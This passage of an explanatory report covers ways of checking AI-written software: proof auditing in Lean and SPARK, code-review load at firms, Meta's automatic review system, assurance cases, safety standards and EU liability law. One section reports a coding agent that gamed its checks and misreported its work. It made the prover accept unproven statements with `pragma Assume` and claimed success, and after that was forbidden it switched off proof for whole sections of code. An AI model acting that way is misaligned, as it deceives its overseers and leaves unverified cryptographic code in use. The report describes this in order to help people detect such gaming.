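where ‖ means joining one piece to the next. The agent wrote K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id. Every proof succeeded, because no obligation mentioned the order. The opening exchange with another computer also worked, because it doesn't use these keys. The fault appeared when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used program by other developers, and the first encrypted packet came out wrong. Two copies of the agent's program would probably have understood each other perfectly, since both would have made the same swap.

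Proofs of functional correctness also miss timing leaks, like the one in the encryption library in the first section. Philipp doesn't describe a particular timing leak, but the team looked for them by running two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, on several of the encryption routines. The agents had to treat a bad result as a failure. These tools test the code on particular runs, so they can miss a leak that a proof about timing would rule out.

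#### An agent that silenced its failures

The agent working on ML-KEM couldn't prove some of the statements it was required to prove, so it added `pragma Assume`, a command that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof. It then reported success, gaming the check much as agents game tests. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp changed the agents' instructions to forbid using the command in this way. The agents then switched off proof for whole sections of code in many places, which had the same effect.

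An outright ban on switching off proof would cause other problems, because some code, such as code that communicates over a network, needs features that SPARK can't analyse. Philipp relies on written instructions and human review to enforce the rule. A team could make the review easier by having a simple program list every assumption and excluded section, and requiring a person to approve each one.

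The study shows that other checks can catch what proofs miss, but it can't show how many defects remain. Philipp didn't separately audit the tests that the agents wrote, and those tests could contain the same misunderstanding as the code. The two faults in FrodoKEM and SSH came from mismatches with published standards. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the prose. With such a specification, the swapped fields would have made the proof fail.

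### How to audit an AI-written proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones, which might exploit bugs or mislead the user. Given Philipp's experience, this is a sensible default. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, proposes four questions about such a proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. An engineer can work through them in this order without reading the proof.

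The first things to check are the statement and every definition it uses. If an agent proves that `refunds` never exceeds `payments`, but has defined `refunds` as zero for every order, the theorem is true but worthless. Buzzard gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. That statement is false, since 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so an agent could prove it only if Lean had a bug. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because the proof will succeed.

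Reading the definitions can be a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has checked all of the important ones. The statement may also differ from what the reader expects. For about 38 of the 290 mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean code, the code didn't state the main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled might have assumed so.

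Engineers need to check an agent's prose explanation separately from its proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof that accompanied it. The Lean theorem doesn't depend on the written proof, but an engineer who uses such an explanation to decide which later changes are safe could be relying on an argument that no software has checked.

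Engineers should next build the proof from a clean copy in a sandbox, since AI-written code could delete files while it compiles. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard made no claim about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The build instructions should name the exact version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files on a website written by an AI model and found that two no longer compiled with the latest version, although the files had not changed.

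The next step is to find out what the proof assumes. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem, which are statements assumed without proof. Most Lean proofs rest on three standard axioms. Any other axiom needs an explanation, and `sorryAx` means that the author left a gap in the proof. In SPARK, the engineer would look for `pragma Assume` and code excluded from the proof. In F\*, the engineer would look for modules whose proofs the tool accepts without checking, like the one in libcrux.

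Comparator automates much of this work. According to Lean, the user supplies a trusted file with the statement, the names of the theorems to check and a list of permitted axioms. The agent's proof goes in a separate file. An engineer who writes the trusted file, or reads it carefully, doesn't have to search the agent's code for a changed definition.

The next step is to recheck the proof with current versions of independent kernels. For Lean, the single command `lake check --paranoid` does this. Its list of axioms covers the whole project, including Lean's basic library, so engineers still need `#print axioms` to see what a particular theorem assumes.

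The results for the 26 files suggest spending the most time on comparing the theorems with the English claims about them. Every kernel accepted all 26 files, but thirteen claims on the website went beyond what the theorems proved. The kernels could not have found any of these errors, because each was a difference between a theorem and an English sentence. The files were small, and AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed some errors.

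For software, the engineer also has to confirm that the program in use runs the code that the proof covers, a step that Buzzard's questions don't cover. Lean-zip, for instance, offered a connection to the original zlib, written in C, alongside its own proved code. A backup program could include lean-zip, cite its theorem and still compress every file with zlib, which the theorem doesn't apply to.

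## How should limited human review time be used?

Every method so far leaves some work for a person, such as comparing a theorem with the claim made about it or deciding whether a failing test checks for something the customer wanted. This work competes with ordinary code review for the same few hours, and agents keep adding more code to review. By June 2026, they were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

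### What happened at firms that adopted agents

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied how agents affect whole companies. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records include code changes, reviews, calendars and entries in Jira, a program where teams list tasks and bugs and mark them resolved.

Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at firms that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't. This removes trends that affect every firm, such as a slow holiday season. The comparison is valid only if the firms would have developed similarly without agents. They argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long trials and legal and security approval take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. The comparison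 would be misleading if firms tended to buy agents just before a big expansion.

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the results of the November 2026 revision, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks (resolved Jira entries) | +13.7% |
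| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The figure for finished tasks is the least certain, because it is only borderline significant and has changed between versions. Jellyfish reported that a preliminary version found no significant increase in features shipped. The August version found no significant increase in finished tasks and ruled out one larger than 12%. The November version has five more months of data, so the change may reflect firms getting better at using agents, but the estimate could easily change again.

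Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to approve changes without reading them, but admits that reviewers at these firms did the opposite. Woodruff thinks pull requests rose more than finished tasks because reviewers caught bad changes and sent them back. This fits the August version, in which a larger share of changes needed revision. Another possible explanation is that each task now takes more pull requests.

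The steady number of bug reports is only mildly reassuring. The study has no data on incidents, such as outages, and the number of bug reports can stay the same while the bugs become more serious. Firms that pay to analyse their engineering may also be more careful than most. In one of the study's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-written changes, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

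Other data suggest that some teams do read less. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites Faros AI, an analytics vendor, which compared periods of low and high AI use at organisations with 22,000 developers in total. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. Faros compared each organisation only with itself, so these increases may partly reflect other changes between the two periods.

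In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive both among 669 developers whose projects had adopted agents and among 228 developers whose projects had not. This comparison suggests that the agents weren't the cause.

### Why a review queue can grow so fast

Suppose the mug shop's engineers can finish 10 reviews a day, and 7 pull requests arrive. They have time to spare on average, but changes still have to wait, because some days bring twelve and some reviews take all morning. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, review times vary at random, and the team takes one change at a time. The mean time from submission to approval is then

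1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (10 − 7),

or a third of a day. If arrivals rise by 36%, to 9.52 a day, the mean time becomes 1 / (10 − 9.52), or about two days. Each change takes six times as long because the team's spare capacity, which clears the backlog after a busy day, has shrunk from three reviews a day to half a review.

The firms Chen and Stratton studied had a similar rise in pull requests, but their approval time rose by only 56%. They may have started with more spare review capacity. If a team can do 10 reviews a day and receives 5 changes a day, a similar rise in pull requests without any extra reviewers would increase its approval time from 0.2 days to 0.31, which is also 56%.

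The firms also spent 43.4% more labour on review. If each review took as much work as before, this would raise capacity in the first example to 14.3 reviews a day and cut the mean time to 0.21 days. If each took about 25% more work, the mean time would be about half a day, which is again close to a 56% rise. Much of the time before approval also comes from nights, meetings and waiting for the author to reply, not from a shortage of reviewers. The published averages don't show how much each of these explanations contributes.

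More slack only helps up to a point. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, and the load on each reviewer doubled. If the mug shop's workload doubled to 14 changes a day and it could still review only 10, the backlog would grow by four every day until the shop changed something. At the company in the study, automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did.

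Hiring more reviewers is slow because they have to know the code. Woodruff reports that in 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, the reviewer was already familiar with it. Suppose two of the shop's engineers can each do five reviews a day, but each knows only half of the code. Each has a separate queue that receives 3.5 changes a day before the increase, so the mean time to get a change reviewed is 1 / (5 − 3.5), or two thirds of a day. With 36% more changes, it is over four days. Teaching both engineers the whole codebase would let whoever is free take the next change.

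### What reviewers find useful

Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then collected 2,590 survey answers there (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Respondents also felt more pressure to review quickly, and one interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

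Most respondents (82%) had used AI to help them review, and most thought it had made their reviews better and faster. But those who had used it found it no easier to keep up than those who hadn't, and if anything slightly harder. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI review makes keeping up harder. It suggests, though, that an AI reviewer alone won't clear the review queue. People still have to check what it reports, and 54% said that its comments missed important issues at least half the time.

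The survey also asked which other strategies people had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The table shows eight of the fourteen strategies.

| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of a change and the decisions in it | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
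| Managers reward or encourage review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request a review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company provides training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

The order partly reflects how common each strategy is. Few people had encountered training, but most of those who had ranked it in their top two. Only about a third of those who had encountered extra people or hours ranked them that high. This comparison is somewhat biased toward rare strategies, because someone who has tried only two has no others to choose from. Newman and colleagues also point out that a strategy people find helpful may not improve reviews, and nobody measured whether these reviewers caught more faults.

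### Authors who check first

The two most popular strategies move work from the reviewer to the author. This makes sense when the author knows what the change is for and can fix simple faults without waiting a day. An engineering manager in the study asks everyone to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, then runs it again to check whether they did.

It works less well if the author hasn't read the agent's code either. Among respondents, 49% said it was more common than before AI for authors to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said it was less common. Some interviewees felt they were coaching the agent through the author, who passed comments between them.

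Longer explanations don't solve this. Awan found that pull request descriptions grew by 76.8% after projects adopted agents. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said descriptions now lacked needed context less often, but 42% said they had to spend extra time on poorly explained changes more often. An agent can easily list its changes, but it may lack the information to explain why anyone wanted them.

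A team could instead ask for a few things that reviewers can check quickly. For a change to the refund code, the author might state how much a customer should get back for returning one of three mugs bought for £24, and show the program refunding that amount. Even this would improve on common practice, since 40% of respondents said that pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time.

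### Smaller changes

Agents have also made changes larger. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said they saw oversized changes more often than before, and 13% said less often. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per human-written change roughly doubled in a year at Meta, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these two increases imply about three times as much code per developer.

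Large changes seem to wait longer for review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents and finds that Claude Code's pull requests had a median size about eight times that of the others and took longer to get a first review. Claude Code's users may have given it harder tasks, so size might not be the reason for the delay.

Splitting a change into four pull requests adds three reviews to the queue without reducing the amount of code. It saves time only if the four reviews take less work in total than one large review, or if different people can do them. It can also hide faults that depend on several parts, like the £30 payout on a £24 order described earlier. If compensation and refunds arrived in separate pull requests, each would look right on its own, so someone would still have to check how they work together.

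### Limiting what comes in

A project can also accept fewer changes for review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes open-source projects that limit how many pull requests outsiders can have open at once, or that turn pull requests off entirely. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 25.9% of reviewers called low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers a major problem. But a project that restricts submissions also loses good changes from newcomers, some of whom would have become maintainers.

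A company can limit its own agents more easily, for example by allowing each engineer only three pull requests awaiting review. The engineer then has a reason to finish one change before starting another. In the queue example, the mean time falls from two days to about 0.4 days if the team stops writing the least useful fifth of its changes.

The loss may be small, because extra code doesn't always lead to software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. They also estimate that AI can hardly replace human effort in producing software, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In the standard formula with this elasticity, if the two kinds of effort start out equally important, output is

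(½·A<sup>−3</sup> + ½·H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Even if A grows without limit, output rises by only 26% unless H grows too. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a firm might gain more from freeing its reviewers' time than from running more agents.

### Sorting changes by risk

A team can also let some changes through without a human review. The value of a review depends on the chance that the change is wrong (p), the chance that the reviewer would notice (d), the cost of the mistake (c) and the time the review takes (t). Each minute of review is worth

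p × d × c / t.

Suppose a new product description has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would cost the shop £20, and takes five minutes to review. A change to the refund code has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that would cost £30,000, and takes half an hour to review. If reviewers notice two thirds of mistakes, each minute spent on the product description saves about 13p on average, and each minute spent on the refund code saves about £13. Reviewing the refund code is therefore the better use of time, even though the code is less likely to be wrong.

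Meta does this sorting on a very large scale with a system called RADAR, which Adams and colleagues describe. For changes written by software, it works roughly as follows:

1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Some programs make fixed, mechanical edits, such as replacing an old command with a new one everywhere. If people have approved such a program, its changes can skip the risk score and the AI review. Meta's coding agent works from "runbooks", saved instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reverted (undid) them.
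2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law. They also exclude runbooks with words like "test" in their names, because Meta doesn't want agents to change its testing software without human oversight.
3. A model trained on past changes predicts how likely this one is to cause an incident. A change from a trusted runbook has to be among the safest 50%, and one from most other AI sources among the safest 20%.
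4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It accepts the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every edit is of a safe kind, such as adding documentation or removing dead code. Any sign of a bug or security weakness sends the change to a person.
5. The change also has to pass deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules and don't depend on a model's judgement.
6. RADAR merges the change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Daily limits of between 10 and 2,000 changes per runbook stop any one of them from flooding the system.

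Changes written by people go through a similar process, but by default only the safest 5% can pass. If a change passes, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague read it later. If it also passes a stricter set of checks, nobody has to read it.

Judging each source of code changes by its record seems sensible. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that the rate at which projects reverted changes differed much more between the best and worst agents than between agents and humans overall. Other parts of Meta's design rely more heavily on the AI reviewer. One part of the company effectively skips the risk score for changes written by software, even though AI reviewers approve many patches that look plausible but are wrong.

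### Did RADAR make review safer?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and had a fiftieth of the incident rate. Their median review time was 35% lower. Adams and colleagues say that the total time to completion fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that other changes took over 330% longer.

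RADAR only handles changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so its low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100,000 changes would cause 100 incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes would cause 60 of them, or one per 167 changes, and the other 90,000 would cause 40, or one per 2,250. The unflagged changes would be more than 13 times as safe before anyone reviewed them. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and sources with bad records, so much of the fifty-fold difference could come from sorting alone.

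The rates are also per change reviewed, and RADAR didn't merge 203,570 of the changes it reviewed. If those changes never went live, they couldn't have caused incidents, so counting them makes the rates look lower. Per merged change, the revert rate would then be about half that of other changes, and the incident rate about a thirtieth.

Meta has one piece of evidence that human reviewers wouldn't have done better. Experts on its staff examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This addresses the right question, but it is the company's own judgement in hindsight. A stronger test would be to have people review a random half of the qualifying changes and compare the results with the other half.

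Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and reports no loss of safety. But it gives only one incident rate and one revert rate for both periods together, so outsiders can't compare before and after.

### Auditing automatic approvals

Teams will face pressure to approve more changes automatically. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's model, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by setting targets for approval time. Faster approval could mean that reviewers have better tools or that they have stopped reading the code.

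The team can tell these apart with an audit in which people fully review a random sample of the automatically approved changes. Mixing the sample in with ordinary pull requests helps, because reviewers might read less carefully if they knew the system had already approved a change.

Even a small audit can detect a serious problem. In the Django experiment, 8.8% of the patches that the best AI reviewer approved would have been wrong. If the same share of a team's automatically approved changes were wrong, and its reviewers noticed two thirds of the wrong changes they audited, an audit of 50 changes would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is as many reviews as the mug shop's engineers do in five days, and they could spread them over several months.

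Audits can't show that mistakes are very rare. By the 3/n rule, finding no mistakes in 300 audited changes would put an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, or 1.5% if reviewers notice only two thirds of wrong changes. An error rate of 1.5% would mean about 5,000 wrong changes among those RADAR merged. That rate might be acceptable for documentation and dead code, where most mistakes are easy to undo, but not for code that handles payments.

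## How is the evidence combined, and who answers for the result?

Code that could injure someone or lose a lot of money usually needs several kinds of evidence, because a proof, a set of tests and an expert's opinion each support a different claim. Engineers can combine this evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for over fifty years, and people still do most of the reviewing.

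The NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) describe the parts of an assurance case in *Explicate ’78*. A case has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. It also has a context, such as the setting in which people will use the system, and assumptions, which the case relies on without arguing for them. For example, a team may argue that its system is safe because it eliminated every hazard it identified, which assumes that it identified every credible hazard.

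### A dose calculator

Suppose a hospital has an agent write a dose calculator for a liquid medicine that nurses give to children. In this invented example, the dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 1,000 mg, and the liquid contains 24 mg per millilitre. A 16 kg child should get 240 mg, or 10 ml. The calculator reads the child's weight from the hospital's records.

The top claim is that nurses on the children's ward can use the calculator without giving a harmful dose. Four claims support it.

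| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The dosing rule suits the ward's patients. | A pharmacist reads the specification and works through difficult cases, such as a premature baby. | The pharmacist may overlook an unusual patient. |
| The code follows the rule for every weight. | A machine-checked proof | The proof has a trusted base, including the compiler. |
| The calculator gets the weight from the records and displays the right volume. | Tests on a copy of the hospital's system | The copy may differ from the real system. |
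| Nurses read the screen correctly and give that volume. | Observation, first in a trial and then in ordinary use | The trial may be too short to include a rare mistake. |

A reviewer should also ask what could go wrong even if all four claims were true. A second nurse might repeat the dose an hour later, for example, and nothing in the table rules this out. The team would have to add a claim about the time between doses.

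Specialists call a recorded doubt a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on managing defeaters, cites earlier work that used language models to find them. This seems a good use of AI, because a person can often dismiss a silly doubt quickly, and a single good one may reveal a missing claim.

### When separate evidence shares an assumption

Now suppose one set of scales on the ward records weights in pounds. The 16 kg child weighs about 35 pounds, so the calculator works out 15 × 35 = 525 mg, or about 22 ml. This is more than twice the right dose, but still below the 1,000 mg limit.

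The evidence in the table could easily miss this. The pharmacist approved a rule in kilograms. The proof shows that the code applies the rule to whatever number it receives. If the testers filled their copy of the records with weights in kilograms, the tests pass too. Each piece of evidence is sound, but all three depend on the same assumption about units.

A shared assumption can matter more than the strength of each check. Suppose each of three checks misses 5% of dangerous faults. If they miss faults independently, only one dangerous fault in 8,000 (0.05<sup>3</sup>) gets past all three. But if 2% of dangerous faults come from an assumption that all three checks share, at least one in 50 gets through.

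These numbers are only an illustration, and formal attempts to calculate confidence in an assurance case have a poor record. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods and got implausible results from each by altering its inventors' own examples. Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a case as a collection of evidence and ignoring the logic of its argument.

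A simpler approach is to list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and look for any that appear more than once. The team can then look for evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption. For the calculator, someone could put a known weight on every set of scales and compare it with the number in the records.

The specification is often the most important shared assumption. Holloway and Graydon found this when they wrote out the assurance case implicit in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. The standard is meant to ensure that software meets its requirements, which makes the software safe only if a separate process has included everything needed for safety in those requirements. A team that follows the standard may therefore correctly implement bad requirements.

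### Evidence after release

Some faults appear only when customers use the software. In a staged rollout, a team gives a change to a small share of users and gradually widens the release if nothing goes wrong. The team monitors errors, complaints and other signs of trouble throughout. If the change causes problems, the team can roll back to the previous version.

A small rollout takes time to reveal rare faults. If the mug shop handles a million returns a year and uses its new refund code for 1% of them, the code handles about 27 returns a day. A fault that affects one return in 1,000 then has only about a 17% chance of occurring in the first week. Monitoring also has to measure the right thing, because the £8 refunds would cause no errors and the customers who profited from them wouldn't complain.

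A run-time check examines a result before the software acts on it. The refund code could block any payment that would take a customer's refunds above what they paid. The dose calculator could prompt the nurse to weigh the child again if the recorded weight is outside the normal range for the child's age, as 35 kg would be for a four-year-old. Such checks are often only a few lines long, so an engineer can understand them without following the rest of the agent's code. The team still has to decide what happens when a check fails. The dose calculator can stop, because the nurse can use a printed table instead, but stopping is not always safe. An Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its guidance system responded to an error by shutting down.

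Rollback suits faults whose effects the team can undo. The shop can pay the difference to a customer who got too little. It should also rehearse the rollback, in case the old code can't read orders that the new code has saved. Nobody can undo an overdose, or take back a customer's address once a stranger has copied it. Monitoring may also fail to detect a leak, and code that serves only 1% of customers may have access to every customer's records.

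For harm like this, the main evidence has to come before release. The hospital can still learn from real patients by running the calculator in the background while nurses work out doses as they did before. Software would record every case where the calculator and the nurse disagreed, which would probably reveal the error with pounds without anyone receiving the wrong dose.

### A healthcare platform whose operator couldn't read the code

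Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe an operator who had to rely on evidence other than the code to assess a whole system. She had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build a healthcare practice's platform, which she couldn't have built alone. It handles scheduling, payroll and less visible jobs such as backups, and it helps with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

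One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed each change without seeing the first one's conversation. For difficult decisions, the operator asked models from several companies the same question, and none of them saw the others' answers. She approved the plan for each feature, tried the result on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. She also decided which lessons the agents could store for later sessions. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing live data. She therefore had control wherever an agent's work would last or affect the practice.

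The operator said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had faults deliberately recreated to confirm that the matching tests failed. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when creating the checks, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. This coverage is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the platform is secure, and the models may have seen those public references in training.

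The clearest failures were in things the operator couldn't see for herself. Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks stopped running and the other 90 passed, the pass rate would be 100%. The most harmful monitor treated long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

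These failures suggest four questions to ask about any monitor:

- Does it observe the outcome that matters? For a backup, this means restoring some data from it.
- Is there evidence that it ran?
- Does a missing result show up as missing?
- What can it do without a person's approval if it is wrong?

The study covers one operator and one platform. The operator helped to create the process, so she may have judged it too generously. The authoring and reviewing agents were all Claude models, so they could share the same mistakes. Ferris and Bonilla had no similar project for comparison, so they can't tell whether the workflow reduced defects. They also didn't assess whether the platform complied with US health-privacy law.

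### What aviation and medical standards require

A healthcare practice can organise its payroll software much as it likes, but an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator. In the US that regulator is the FAA, and its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the DO-178C standard as one way to show compliance, but not the only one. The standard has five levels, based on the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E has no requirements.

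At Levels A and B, DO-178C requires much of the verification to be independent, which means that someone other than an item's developer has to check it, or a tool has to do an equivalent job. Holloway and Graydon list the checks that need independence at Level B, such as whether the source code complies with its detailed requirements and whether those requirements comply with the more general ones.

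The FAA's circular predates coding agents and doesn't address whether one agent can independently check another's work. A new copy of the agent that wrote the code might formally count as independent, but it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Aviation also has rules about trusting tools. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that if a team plans to use a tool's output without full manual verification, it must qualify the tool by showing that it works reliably for its intended purpose. Qualification has five levels, and level 1 is the strictest.

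| How the team uses the tool | Software at Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It automates a check, and the team also uses its verdict to reduce other work. | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It automates a check and could miss an error. | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If nobody checked a coding agent's Level A code, the agent would need the strictest qualification. That would be very hard, because the team would have to specify the agent's behaviour, show that the agent meets the specification and reassess it whenever the model changed. The team can avoid qualifying the agent by verifying its code as thoroughly as it would a person's. A proof kernel should be much easier to qualify, because it is small, always gives the same result for the same proof and adds nothing to the aircraft's software.

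A proof alone isn't enough for certification. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), which describes a system for verifying AI-written Java code, calls its results evidence toward an assurance case. Certification would also need validated requirements, qualified tools, independence, records of the process, version control and a review of the assurance case.

The main international standard for medical software is IEC 62304. It requires manufacturers to plan, specify, design, test and maintain software through a documented process, and to manage risks and changes throughout. As amended in 2015, it has three safety classes. The strictest, Class C, covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. The dose calculator would probably be in Class C unless something outside the software, such as a pharmacist who checks every dose, made serious harm unlikely.

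The manufacturer has to meet these requirements even if an agent writes the code. An agent can also write all the required documents in minutes, so having a complete set is now weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the risks. Recent guidance on AI often deals with a different problem. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance covers medical devices that contain AI, not ordinary software that AI has written.

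### Who is liable?

If the calculator harms a child, the family can't sue the agent, so a person or an organisation has to pay. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes liability easier to establish in the EU. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it explicitly treats software as a product.

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", so neither the old law nor the new one covered products first sold on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December" in May.

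A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one made, or puts their name on one. The definition includes organisations that develop products for their own use, so a hospital that had an agent write its calculator could count as the manufacturer. It is less clear when the company behind the agent would be liable. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer, but a coding agent isn't normally part of the program it writes.

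The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data such as family photos. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't create liability by themselves, according to the introduction to an earlier version of the text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). A child's overdose would therefore fall under the directive, while a wrong refund or a leaked address would fall under other laws. The same introduction extends the rules to software that people use over the internet, but not to source code as such. Volunteers who give away open-source software aren't liable, but a company that builds it into a product is.

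The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. This could be nearly impossible with code that few people understand, so the directive eases the burden of proof. If a claim is plausible, the company has to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

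The company can try to rebut these presumptions, and an assurance case would help by showing why the team believed the software was safe. It would also show which doubts the team knew about and accepted.

Not understanding the code is unlikely to be a defence. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence in some cases. The test is objective, so the defence fails if specialists or existing tools could have found the defect, even if the company's own engineers couldn't. Manufacturers also remain liable for faulty updates under their control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. They can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

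A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue over harm caused by carelessness with AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over reviving such rules. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), one member, Brando Benifei, discusses how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that develop and use an AI system.

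### What can a signature cover?

Many organisations require a named person to approve each release. A common objection is that approval means little if the person can't judge the code, and it's true that such approval is weak evidence that the code is correct. Suppose 10% of changes are wrong, and the approver accepts 95% of correct changes and 90% of wrong ones. Then 9.5% of the accepted changes are still wrong. Approval could even do harm if colleagues check less carefully because they think somebody else has checked.

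*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes that engineers approve a short formal specification, perhaps 25 lines long, instead of reading the code or its proof. Automated checks would come first. One would reject any proof that contains unproved assumptions. Another would put faults into the program and confirm that the proof then fails. A separate agent would write test cases from the original request and prove that the specification implies them.

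Hickey estimates that this would reduce human review by more than 90%, but hasn't yet measured the reduction. In a small trial with five software components, having an agent specify and verify its own code cost up to 2.9 times as much as usual. The signature would still depend on the signer's skill, since even assertions of a line or two often misled Kaufman and Murali's programmers.

It therefore makes sense to ask people to sign for what they can judge. The pharmacist can sign for the dosing rule after working through cases in ordinary units. An engineer can sign that the proof has no unexplained assumptions and covers the version the hospital will install. The ward manager can sign for the trial with nurses. Each needs enough time to examine the evidence, and the authority to refuse. Ferris and Bonilla's operator had this authority, because nothing reached the live system until she agreed.

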